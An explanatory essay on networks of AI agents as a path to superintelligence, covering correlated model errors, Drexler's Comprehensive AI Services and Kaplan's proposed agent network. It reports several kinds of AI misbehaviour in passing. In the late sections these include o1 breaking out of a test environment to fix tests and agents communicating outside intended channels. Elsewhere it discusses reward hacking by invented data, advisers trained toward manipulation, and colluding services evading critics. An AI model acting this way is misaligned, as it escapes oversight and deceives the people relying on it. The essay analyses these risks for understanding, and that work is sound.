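# Networks of AI agents as a route to superintelligence, and the dangers particular to them

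## What a network of agents is, and what would count as superintelligence

A network of AI agents is a group of AI systems that divide up a task, share what they find and combine the results. Companies already run such networks, for example to research questions on the web. A network might reach superintelligence even if none of its agents does so alone, much as a research institute can solve problems that no one member of its staff could. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, counts this as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside bigger models trained on more data, new kinds of algorithm, and AI that speeds up AI research. It adds that scientists understand little of what emerges when very many agents interact, and this applies to the dangers as well as the abilities.

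### A team of five

Suppose a user asks how much of Europe's lithium could come from recycled batteries by 2035. One agent splits the question into three: how many batteries will wear out, how much lithium recyclers recover today, and which new plants are under construction. It hands each part to a separate search agent. A fifth agent checks the figures that come back. In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a product that works roughly this way, with a lead agent that delegates to specialised subagents working in parallel.

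Each of the five runs on a base model, a trained neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the network at the end of pre-training, the long first stage in which developers feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. Writers on agent networks use it more loosely for whatever network an agent runs on, which is the useful sense here.

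A base model only turns an input into an output. An agent uses a base model to pursue a task over many steps, choosing its own actions. Its tools are the software it can operate, such as a search engine, a calculator or a program that runs code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by this ability to act, with direct effects on other systems.

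The agent that splits the question and assigns the parts is called the orchestrator, though an ordinary program can also do that job. If the three search agents run on the same base model, they are copies that differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. A developer might use it to train the checker, rewarding it for every wrong figure it catches.

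The members of an AI network can be copied, unlike those of a human organisation. Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator can duplicate an AI system along with its memory, pause it, and restart it on another machine. If one search agent has discovered that a database is years out of date, the operator can copy that experience to a thousand others. Copies can also directly share the adjustments that training makes to their neural networks.

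### What "one architecture" can mean

Descriptions of agent networks often have all the agents sharing "one architecture", and the phrase covers at least three different arrangements.

In the first, the agents are copies of the same base model. In the second, they share a coordinating architecture, which is the rules and software through which agents divide work, exchange results and settle conflicts. The lithium team has one, in which the orchestrator assigns tasks, the searchers report in a fixed format, and the checker can send a figure back. These rules don't require the five agents to run on the same model. In the third, the agents share much less. Two agents with different owners may have only a communication protocol in common, a standard format for messages, much as two firms both use email. They can exchange requests, but no shared rule determines who does which task or who gives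 way when they disagree.

(Engineers also use "architecture" for the design of a neural network. Most leading models have the same one, the transformer, so agents that share an architecture in this sense may have little else in common.)

The difference matters most when the agents make mistakes. Suppose each of three search agents misreads a certain kind of table one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will misread the same table one time in a thousand, and comparing their answers will expose nearly every mistake. If they are copies that misread the same tables, all three will be wrong together one time in ten, and comparing their answers will expose none of the mistakes.

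Real models fall between these extremes, but closer to the bad one than their different brand names suggest. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Using models from different vendors may therefore add less variety to a team than expected.

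The same study is relevant to the fifth agent in the lithium team. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated weaker models because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it would have given the same answers. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own family. A checker that runs on the searchers' base model will therefore tend to approve the mistakes it shares with them, which are the ones it most needs to catch.

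Mixing models helps, then, but less than one would hope. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even across developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by models from three rival companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so for this purpose the three models were nearly the same forecaster. The comparison with humans is rough because the human range comes from earlier literature, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

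Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) turn the point into a formula in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They count "effective channels", the separate lines of reasoning in a group's output, so two agents that reason almost identically make up one channel. Let K be the number of channels and α the chance that a further channel supplies evidence the group still lacks. In their simplified model, the share of the original uncertainty that remains is on average at most (1 − α)^K. If α is one half, one channel leaves up to 50% of the uncertainty and two leave up to 25%. The number of agents does not appear in the formula. In their experiments, which used small open models, extra copies helped at first and then hardly at all, and two diverse agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones.

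Agents that share a base model are easy to multiply and coordinate, but they also share blind spots. A network with a common rulebook can include agents with different blind spots, if someone makes the effort to find those agents.

### Trained for a role, or told to play one

The easier way to make the fifth agent a checker is to write "you are a sceptical fact-checker" into its instructions and leave its neural network unchanged. The other way is to turn it into a task-trained agent by training that network further, on thousands of claims with known errors, until it becomes better at checking.

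The literature often doesn't distinguish agents that run on different models from copies of one model that are assigned different roles. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, puts agents on different models and agents with "distinct functional specializations" in one category. Under that definition, a copy might count as a specialist just because it was assigned a role.

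Job titles do have some effect. Yang and colleagues tested this on a set of school mathematics problems, keeping the pool of base models fixed and varying only the assigned personas. When eight agents voted on the answer, varied personas raised accuracy from 90.5% to 93.7%. When eight agents debated it, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 85.7%, though with only two debaters it fell slightly. A persona can change how a model uses what it already knows, but it cannot supply a skill that the network lacks.

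Training can. *Dr. MAS* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a team similar to the lithium one, with a verifier, a search agent and an answering agent. In one version, all three ran on the same model, which had seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In another, the verifier kept that model while the other two ran on a smaller one from a different developer. The mixed team did almost as well and cost 41.8% less to run. This is also a small demonstration that agents running on different models can work together under one set of rules.

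Further training may not remove the blind spots of a base model. Two of the models that Kim and colleagues compared came from Meta. One handles only text, and the other also handles images and appears to derive from a close relative of the first. They gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. This is only one pair, and training for a narrower job might make two models differ more. But a team of specialists that all descend from one base model may be much less diverse than its list of roles suggests.

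### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom originally thought that a group could not qualify as a superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A set of networked computers could meet this definition, but companies and the scientific community could not, because they "are not intellects" and do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

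By 2014, when he published *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had included groups in the concept, which the book divides into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, just as people can do many that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", according to the definition that EA Forum's *collective superintelligence* entry takes from the book. If companies and scientific fields count as cognitive systems, no existing one can qualify, because it would have to vastly outperform itself.

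The collective form does best on work that divides into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates the limit with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only a bit faster than one. Communication also slows groups down. The guide concludes that a comparably fast single mind could do at least as well as a group at anything. It considers a possible exception, that groups bring together different knowledge and approaches, but answers that one fast mind could vary its approach over time. The evidence on correlated errors makes that answer doubtful for AI systems, since running a model for longer does not remove its blind spots.

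By mid-2025, Anthropic's engineers had found that teams of agents did well on work that had many parallel parts or involved more information than one agent can hold at once. The teams did badly when every agent needed the same context or each step depended on the others. The engineers put most programming in this second group, though better agents may have changed that since.

The old complaint about real-time conversation still applies, though less strongly. The user of the lithium team can get an answer from the orchestrator in seconds, but that answer won't include the work of the other four agents. *Superintelligence 5* makes the same point about a shop, where an employee can stop a thief at once, but any intelligence the company contributes went into its procedures long before.

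### The bar that Google DeepMind researchers set

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. One such system may consist of millions of instances running in parallel, so a network can qualify on the same terms as a single model. This avoids the question of what counts as one mind. They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, for a lower milestone, a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Other researchers at Google DeepMind use the term patchwork AGI for general intelligence that first appears in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI.

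To set a concrete bar for superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would have to beat them reliably, in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with unlimited technology they could build a superintelligence to do the work, and no system could ever be shown to surpass them.

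By this definition, a superintelligence is more capable than large human organisations across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. The breadth requirement excludes AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else. It would also exclude a network that only solved one famous mathematics problem, however hard. The comparison with organisations excludes a group of agents that merely outperforms one person, which is unremarkable for a group. The definition has no practical test, and Genewein and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to measure general intelligence beyond the human level with a finite set of tasks.

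### Two questions for any network

Even if a network doesn't meet that bar, we can still ask whether it does things that none of its members could do alone and whether it fails in ways that none of them would.

The first requires a fair comparison. Five agents usually use more computing power than one, so a better answer about lithium proves little unless a single agent is given the same total computing power and number of attempts. Time also complicates the comparison. A thousand agents may finish in a day what would take one agent three years, and whether the single agent counts as able to do it depends on how long people are willing to wait. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether extra agents are a better use of computing power than a larger model, and how much a group of copies with different instructions can gain from working together.

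For the second question, copies that all misread the same table are a borderline case. Any one of them would have made the mistake alone, but the group adds false confidence because three matching answers look like confirmation.

In a clearer case, the first search agent guesses at a recovery rate and writes it into the team's shared notes. The second repeats the figure, the third cites the second, and the checker sees three sources in agreement and approves. An agent working alone would have no colleagues to mistake for independent evidence, so a developer who tested the five agents one at a time could easily find nothing wrong. In larger networks, the concern extends to group agents, which are groups that can usefully be described as having their own goals and making their own decisions. Those goals may include some that nobody gave to any member.

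## Drexler's proposal of 2019: superintelligence from task-limited services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, made the first detailed case that AI could reach superintelligence without any single system that resembles a mind. The report came out of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, and several of its sections respond to Bostrom's book. Drexler proposed a growing collection of limited systems that together could do any task, including building more such systems. He thought that writers on AI risk had focused too narrowly on the "AGI agent", a system that is good at everything, pursues its own goals in the world and rewrites itself to become smarter.

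Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, he explained that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in AGI. The services are general as a collection, without any single service needing to be.

### What a service is

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The task is limited in its purpose, its time and computing power, and what the system may affect, and it ends when the system delivers a result. Drexler's favourite example is translation, in which the system receives a text and returns it in another language. A translation system would do better if it knew more chemistry, history and psychology than any human being. Drexler saw no harm in letting it learn all this, because it would use the knowledge for a task that ends when the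 translation is finished.

Some services are agents. For example, Drexler counts a self-driving car as a service provider, even though it chooses its own actions for a whole journey. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, he described agents as useful products of AI technology but not central to it. He wanted to avoid a single system that combined broad ability, open-ended goals and self-modification.

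A collection of thousands of services needs a way to send each request to the right one. Drexler sketches a method in which a neural network turns every request and every service into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that the vectors for a request and a suitable service point in similar directions. If q is the vector for the request and s the vector for a service, their similarity is (q·s)/(|q||s|), which is close to 1 for a good match and close to 0 for an unrelated pair. The request goes to the service with the highest score or, if no service scores well, to a service that builds new ones. Drexler borrows the method from online shops. Alibaba was already using vectors to match customers with products on a scale of billions.

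### How services could automate AI research

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers usually pictured one program that improves itself, but Drexler argued that the explosion doesn't require one. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate AI research one task at a time, because that research consists of human tasks. By 2017 researchers had systems that searched for better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define the range of designs to search.

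A development service would interpret the client's request, ask questions, propose a design, build and test the new system, monitor it in use and later upgrade it. The system can stay fixed between upgrades. Drexler stressed that software, unlike a person, can separate learning from doing. A translation program, for example, need not learn while it translates. Its developer can collect the experience of every copy in use and train the next version on it, as Tesla was doing with its cars. If N cars pool their experience, they gather a given amount of driving in 1/N of the time one car would need.

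The development services are produced by other development services, so the collection keeps improving although no system in it rewrites itself. Drexler saw no obvious limit to the pace. He thought people could keep control even at high speed by leaving the improvement of algorithms to machines, while still deciding what the research was for and inspecting its products before anyone used them. Taking part in the research would slow it down, but he thought that setting its aims and monitoring its products would not. He left open what the monitors should look for, which is a large gap if the products arrive faster than anyone can study them.

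### A drug, from request to prescription

Drexler used biomedical research as an example because others had used it to warn about superintelligence. The AI researcher Nate Soares had imagined a superintelligence with the task of curing cancer, which might steal resources and kidnap people for its experiments. Drexler replied that no developer would assign all of cancer research to one system as a single task. The research already consists of many different jobs, which many different services could take over.

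Suppose a hospital wants a drug for a rare kidney cancer. A conversational service discusses with the hospital what the drug should do, whether it has to be a pill, and which side effects patients would tolerate. Another service turns the answers into a specification that includes a protein to block and a maximum toxicity. A design service generates candidate molecules, a simulation service predicts how each would behave, and a scoring service ranks them. These three services repeat the cycle until some candidates meet the specification. Competing design services work on the same problem, and critic services check every proposal for dangers. If no existing service can predict kidney damage from this class of molecule, a development service trains one, and later projects can use it too.

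Laboratory services make the best candidates and test them on cells. People have already decided what the drug is for and how much to spend on it, and the law requires them to make further decisions from here on. An ethics board decides whether trials may begin, a regulator decides whether the company may sell the drug, and a doctor and a patient decide whether to use it. AI services can help prepare these decisions, for example by describing a trial's likely effects on patients or flagging the parts of a long plan that people would probably object to. Drexler did not think this oversight held the project back, because finding out what people want is part of making something they want.

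No service in the chain has the goal of curing cancer. The design service's task ends when it delivers its list of molecules, and kidnapping people for drug tests would not help it do that. Together, the services can produce a drug that none could produce alone, but combining them also creates new ways to fail. If the second service writes down the wrong toxicity limit, the resulting drug will be dangerous even if every later service does its job perfectly.

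### Why Drexler thought services safer

Bostrom had argued that an agent with almost any long-term goal has reasons to preserve itself, gather resources and become more intelligent, because these would help it achieve that goal. Drexler answered with another of Bostrom's claims, that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its goals can be. A highly intelligent system could therefore have a goal that ends within hours, and taking over a power station would be a waste of effort for such a goal. Drexler also expected the pressure for efficiency to help, because a translator that developers had optimised hard for cost would have no capacity to spare for plotting.

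Advice is a harder case, since an adviser can affect the world through the people who listen to it. Let p be the chance that a client accepts a piece of advice, and v the expected value of the outcome if the client does. If rejected advice is worth nothing, a developer who trains an adviser to get results is rewarding p × v, and the adviser can raise its score by becoming more persuasive. Drexler proposed rewarding v alone, which removes the incentive to manipulate. He admitted that the market might restore it, because the advisers people most enjoy hearing from may sell best.

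Drexler also wanted services to check one another. A common objection was that superintelligent systems would collude against the people who relied on them. He listed conditions that make collusion easier, such as a small number of actors, similar histories and goals, and repeated dealings in which everyone can see what the others do. Designers can avoid these conditions by using many different proposers and critics, giving each only the information its task requires, and starting each case with fresh copies that remember nothing of the last one. A single critic can then expose a deception, so adding systems could make the whole more trustworthy even if nobody fully trusts any one of them.

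This argument depends heavily on the critics differing from one another. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such variety is harder to get than Drexler assumed.

### Would people buy general agents instead?

The dispute is older than Drexler's report. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route, displays it and leaves the driving to the user. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such "tool AIs" would lose out to agents, because people would rather be taken to their destination than given directions.

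A human in the loop also limits the speed of the whole system. If human checks take half the time of each decision in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. In chess played by teams of people and computers, the people at first chose most of the moves, and later picked from the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, sometimes just a click on the wrong square.

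Branwen also makes the less obvious claim that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up will achieve more with the same resources. And since an agent can always limit itself to answering questions, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. The essay also reports a different worry of Bostrom's about tools, that once a tool searches for solutions well enough, it will find dangerous "creative" plans among them.

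Drexler granted part of the economic argument. He expected machines to take over decisions in missile defence and fast trading, where a delay can mean defeat. Long-range strategy seemed different to him because speed matters less there and mistakes are more serious. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options to choose from. Buyers who want an agent could order one built for their task that does not redesign itself. A collection of services can also choose its data and look things up, so the advantages in intelligence that Branwen describes do not require a single system. Drexler still expected somebody to build AGI agents unless others prevented it, because so many people had long wanted to. He hoped that by then AI services would be strong enough to keep such agents in check.

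Drexler guessed that task-limited services would be cheaper to build than a single system with every ability, because combining the abilities would be difficult and would gain nothing. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, called its ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but was sceptical about many of its conclusions.

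### Could a system of tools act like an agent?

*Tools want to become agents*, a short post, describes what could happen when someone tells an AI tool to find the best plan for reaching a goal with the resources at hand. The AI is itself one of those resources, and may be the most powerful, so the best plan may be to put it to work and let it improve itself. Anyone who carried out that plan would turn the tool into an agent, even though it had only answered a question. In a collection of services, the plan might go straight to another service that carries it out, with no person involved.

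Drexler's reply draws on rational choice theory, in which an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Even if every member of a group does this, the group as a whole need not maximise anything. A client can also ask one member to criticise a competing member's proposal, which is impossible with a single mind.

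Drexler accepted that a large system of services would tend to gather resources and improve its own technology. The world economy already does both, and hardly anyone thinks it has a will. He called such tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light. He argued that anyone who says a diffuse system would take steps to become an agent is assuming that it already is one.

These replies show that a group of services need not be an agent, but they do not rule out its becoming one. Drexler conceded that there is no sharp boundary between the two, and that connected services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Evolution produced human minds from much simpler creatures without a plan, and competition between services could work in a similar way. He called for more research on the conditions under which this would happen.

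A group can also do harm without being an agent. Branwen points out that Google Maps changes the traffic it reports on, because so many drivers follow its advice. Each driver gets a route that looks fast, but together the drivers can slow traffic across a whole area. No part of the system has the goal of causing traffic jams, and testing the route-finder on one car would not reveal the problem.

### The forecast in 2026

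Drexler was right that AI would take over AI research piece by piece. By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and did a growing share of their research.

Drexler wrongly expected separate systems for separate services. A single language model can translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions. Four years after the report, he acknowledged that this had significantly weakened his case against putting broad abilities into one system, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. General agents have since become the industry's main product, largely for the reasons that Branwen gave. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that companies try to make their AIs more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

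Within a large job, though, the work often looks much as Drexler described. In Anthropic's research product, for example, the lead agent uses each subagent as a service, even though the subagent is a general system.

This arrangement keeps Drexler's division of labour but loses some of the safety he expected from it. His racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers because it has no room for them, but a general model told to check a table of recycling rates can still write software, make plans and persuade people. Only its instructions and the limits on its access confine it to that task. Those limits can fail, as in a case cited on the same web page, in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

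## Kaplan's proposal of 2024: many trained agents on one transparent architecture

Drexler wanted AI to reach superintelligence through limited services, with autonomous agents as one useful product among many. Craig Kaplan, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, makes the agents the main component. *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence* (Kaplan, 2024), a white paper from his firm iQ Company, proposes that people train large numbers of agents and connect them, along with human members, through one set of rules. Kaplan calls the agents Advanced Autonomous Artificial Intelligences, or AAAIs. He expects superintelligence to arise in the network as a whole, so no single agent needs to be superintelligent.

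In the same paper, Kaplan described the language models of the time as typically mediocre and well short of top human experts in many fields. Yet he also wrote that a network of them could deliver safe superintelligence "today", while anyone relying on a larger model would have to wait two to ten years. His claim therefore depends heavily on what the network's rules can do.

### Opaque members, readable rules

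Kaplan calls these rules a common symbolic architecture. In symbolic AI, the field's oldest approach, programmers write down what a system knows as explicit rules, so anyone can check how it works. Kaplan studied under Herbert Simon, who helped write one of the first such programs, the Logic Theorist of 1956. The approach stalled because even a five-year-old knows far too much for anyone to write down. Machine learning avoids this problem by letting neural networks learn from examples, but nobody can say where in a large network a particular piece of knowledge is stored. Kaplan wants members that use neural networks internally to interact through explicit rules.

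Kaplan presents this as a solution to three problems. One is the lack of transparency, since developers cannot see how their models reach an answer. He would leave each agent opaque and make only the agents' joint work readable, with a record that people can audit.

Kaplan, who worked on software quality at IBM, also thinks developers approach safety in the wrong order. They train a model, then ask it for dangerous things and correct it when it complies. He compares this to Whack-a-Mole, because a user can always disguise a forbidden question as research for a novel. He would build safety into the rules of cooperation and use testing only to confirm that the design works.

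The remaining problem is alignment, which means keeping the goals of a superintelligence in line with those of people. Kaplan relies on millions of people to teach their agents what they know and value, and on the members of the network to vote on its ethics.

### A flood plan on the network

An older patent, *Method and system for asynchronous online distributed problem solving* (Kaplan, 2006), comes closest to giving a detailed procedure, but it describes a system with only human members. iQ Company says on its *Research* page that it later expanded its early designs for human crowds to include AI agents, so the newer network would probably work similarly.

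If a coastal town has €50 million to spend on flood defences, the patented system arranges the problem as a tree, with the town's question at the top and smaller problems below it, such as how high the water will rise, what a sea wall would cost, and whether restored marshland would protect the town for less money. A table of rewards directs the members' attention, so if they are all working on the wall, the system raises the reward for work on the marsh. According to the patent's first claim, as reproduced by the patent-data company RPX, the members don't need to communicate outside the system, and there is practically no limit to their number.

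On the newer network, an engineer's personal agent might work on the wall while another agent works on the marsh. Each posts its goals and results where other members can see them. In *Designing Safer, More Transparent AI Systems With Dr. Craig Kaplan* (2025), an episode of the podcast Smart Business Revolution, Kaplan added that the network could examine an agent's goal before the agent acts on it. Other members could then stop an agent that proposed to save the town by diverting the water into a neighbouring village. Eventually, cost estimates show that the money can protect the harbour or a low-lying district of cheap housing, but not both. The members vote on which to protect because the choice depends on values.

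In the white paper, Kaplan does not explain what would count as a reward for an AI agent, or what would prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way that the makers of the task did not intend. For example, an agent might post a long and impressive study of the marsh with invented measurements. He also does not specify how much of its reasoning an agent must post, who decides that a goal is unethical, or how the network turns votes into rules. He mentions new methods that let the whole network learn as it works, but does not describe them.

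For details, he refers readers to more than 1,800 pages of patent applications. The application on AAAIs has 177 pages and 82 claims. iQ Company's *AI & AGI Patents Pending* lists ten applications, including one for adding self-awareness and more autonomy to the systems described in the others.

### What the record would show

Kaplan bases his case for transparency on a comparison with people. He told the host of Smart Business Revolution that their minds were black boxes to each other, but that once the host spoke or acted, he knew what the host had been thinking.

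This claim is too strong even for people. An adviser may recommend the sea wall because they think it is the best defence or because they own shares in the company that would build it, and the recommendation could be worded identically in both cases. People can use the record to tell honest agents from dishonest ones only if the two post different things, and a dishonest agent that knows about the record has a strong incentive to post what an honest one would.

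A readable record is still useful. In the lithium team, where one agent's guess came to be treated as fact through repetition, it would show that three apparent sources all led back to the same agent. A dishonest agent would also have to lie in the record, where another member might check the figures. A summary of *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) lists interpretability among the possible advantages of a collective over a single AGI, though it adds that a collective may be harder to fine-tune and manage. But the record must be complete, and agents can communicate outside the intended channels, as some did in July 2026.

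People also have to read the agents' messages. Kaplan often speaks of a million agents working with a million people. If each agent posts one message a minute, the network produces 1.44 billion messages a day. A person who reads one every ten seconds for eight hours can read 2,880, so reading them all would take 500,000 full-time readers, half of the network's human members.

In *Safe and Responsible SuperIntelligence with Dr. Craig Kaplan*, an episode of the podcast Conversations with Zena, my AI Colleague, Kaplan said that agents may one day think so fast that a human member of the network will seem to them as slow as a growing tree. He proposes that some agents watch the others. But he criticises Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which one model polices another according to a written list of principles, for making AI responsible for the safety of AI, and his own network would end up doing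 the same. It would have many more watchers, but that helps only if they notice different things. If most personal agents run on the same few base models, Kim and colleagues' results suggest that many of them will miss the same problems.

Openness may even make collusion easier. Drexler's list of conditions that favour collusion included repeated dealings in which everyone can see what the others do. Personal agents that stay on a network for years and read one another's posts fit that description. A designer could let only auditors see the full record, but the agents would then have less of one another's work to build on.

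### How much safety the rules can hold

Some safety rules work regardless of the agents' goals. If the network's software releases money only after two named people approve, an agent cannot use the network to divert the town's €50 million without their approval. Kaplan is right that good design is better than later testing here, because no amount of testing could show that none of a million agents would ever try.

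Most of what people mean by safety is harder to write down. A rule against harming people is useless unless something can recognise harm. The network would have to judge, for example, whether leaving the cheap housing exposed is harmful, or whether a marsh that brings back mosquitoes is. That takes everyday knowledge which, by Kaplan's own account, the builders of symbolic systems failed to capture. The network would have to rely on its neural networks instead, so the judgement would be made in the opaque part of the system.

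Kaplan also wants the network to be predictable, but explicit rules alone probably can't achieve this. A spreadsheet with clear formulas still gives unpredictable totals if nobody can predict the numbers people enter. The problem grows if the network keeps learning, since a network that engineers checked in January may behave differently by June.

### Must a network beat its best member?

In the white paper, Kaplan wrote that the network "will always remain more powerful and intelligent than any of its components". If somebody trains a far better model, it can join the network, which will then improve.

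A network should never do worse than its strongest member, provided it can identify which member is strongest on each problem and return that member's answer without letting weaker members change it. A majority vote can fail to do this. If three members vote on yes-or-no questions, one is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 79% of the time. The group would do better to let its best member decide alone.

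By October 2025 Kaplan had qualified the claim. He told Smart Business Revolution that a million copies of the smartest AI, together with a million people, would beat a single copy "unless you really mess up the way that they're coordinated". This version is much easier to defend, but it doesn't show that the coordination would be good enough, and the copies would all share the same blind spots.

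A very strong new member would cause a different problem. If one model is far better than the rest, the network will do best by relying on it for nearly everything, so most of the thinking will happen inside a single opaque system and the readable record will consist largely of that system's conclusions. The claim that the network can absorb any stronger model therefore weakens the claim that it keeps the thinking visible.

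### The comparison with law

Kaplan points out that society is reasonably safe although nobody can read minds. Laws regulate what people do, and the police don't need to know how a brain works. He thinks rules could regulate AI agents in the same way.

In some respects, agents should be easier to police than people. An operator can pause an agent, inspect its memory and record every message it sends through the network, which no free country could do to its citizens. Kaplan's network could also examine a plan before an agent carries it out, whereas courts mostly deal with crimes after they happen.

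But law also depends on facts about people that may not hold for agents. A criminal cannot copy himself. Police officers and criminals think at about the same speed. Most people would not kill their neighbours even if it were legal, so the law has to restrain only a minority. Kaplan claims that his designs include ways to police bad agents that are faster and more intelligent than people, but he does not describe them in the white paper.

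Copying weakens the comparison most. If one agent in a thousand misbehaves, each for its own reasons, a network of a million agents contains 1,000 that misbehave and 999,000 that might stop them. But if the million are copies with a common flaw, an input that makes one misbehave may make all of them misbehave, including those that might have stopped the others.

### Teaching values and voting on them

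Kaplan wanted to keep people on the network so that they could help with unfamiliar problems, where he expected AI agents to struggle, and pass on their values. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) makes a related argument about AI research, recommending AI that works with human researchers over AI that improves itself without them. People's help with unfamiliar problems will matter less as agents improve. Their values might matter just as much if, as Kaplan holds, following Simon, reason can work out how to reach a goal but cannot choose the goal.

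Kaplan expects personal agents to learn values from the people around them, much as children do. Asked why humans should remain involved at all, he conceded that an agent could one day override what it had learned, "but why would it?" Children, he said, usually turn out well if their parents set a good example. But children are born with much of what makes an upbringing work, such as a need for affection. An agent can learn exactly what its owner values without caring about any of it.

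In the white paper, Kaplan gives a vote to all participating humans "(and their associated AI agents)". People keep control of the outcome if an agent only casts its owner's vote, but not if every agent has its own. In *DeepSeek, Nvidia, AI Investing, and Our Future* (Kaplan, 2025), he imagines networks of billions of agents and millions of people. If each agent had its own vote in a network of two billion agents and two million people, people would cast about one vote in a thousand, and anyone who could afford to run more agents would have more votes.

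Even a fair count would measure only what the majority wants. If the harbour's workers outnumber the residents of the low-lying district, the network may vote, within its rules, to let the district flood. Disagreements between cultures go deeper. Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input to AI, reported in her talk *AI + Democracy* on research in 70 countries. It found that 43% of people would use AI for emotional support and 25% accepted romantic relationships with AI, while religious populations strongly opposed them. Siddarth shares Kaplan's hope that personal agents could serve democracy, but expects interactions between agents to multiply faster than governments can keep up. Kaplan writes that he has developed many methods for resolving conflicts between values, but the white paper explains none of them.

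The white paper offers only initial alignment and ways to update it later, and Kaplan does not promise that good values will last. The 2025 essay describes networks that grow to cover whole countries and eventually merge into a "Planetary Intelligence", while people increasingly just supply the goals. Kaplan expects a golden age if most people and governments prefer mutual prosperity to domination, and thinks catastrophe is possible if they don't. On this account, the network amplifies whatever values people bring to it, so its safety depends on those values already being good.

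### A hedge fund as evidence

Kaplan's main evidence comes from finance. In 2006 his firm created PredictWallStreet, which used algorithms to combine forecasts from ordinary investors. According to iQ Company, the platform powered more than $2 billion of stock trades and contributed to a hedge fund's top-10 performance in 2018, before another company acquired it in 2020. Kaplan often describes this as beating the best minds on Wall Street. His biography for ABET, which accredits engineering degrees, states more exactly that the fund ranked in the top ten among market-neutral hedge funds, which try to make money whether the market rises or falls.

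This is an achievement in a competitive business, but one good year out of fourteen is weak evidence of lasting superiority. A fund with a 5% chance each year of reaching the top ten by luck would have about an even chance of doing so at least once in fourteen years.

The task was also unusually suited to a crowd. Each investor answers the same narrow question, an algorithm combines the answers, and the market soon shows whether they were right. Nobody has to divide up the problem or build on anyone else's reasoning. *Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, 2025) argues that pooling answers works for forecasts and numerical estimates but struggles with complex, open-ended problems like those organisations face. Louis Rosenberg has a commercial interest in this claim, since he runs the rival firm Unanimous AI and sells an alternative in which large groups hold structured conversations. The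 point still applies to the flood plan, because averaging a sea wall with a marsh produces nothing useful.

Most importantly, the fund's investors were people, so its results don't show whether autonomous agents would stay honest on such a network, or whether its rules would restrain them. The white paper reports no test of a network of AAAIs, although Kaplan wrote that his company had finished turning the design into a working system. In October 2025 the host of Smart Business Revolution asked him whether any AI company had adopted his inventions. He replied that it was hard to know, but that the industry was moving in the direction he proposed anyway, from single agents towards communities of them.

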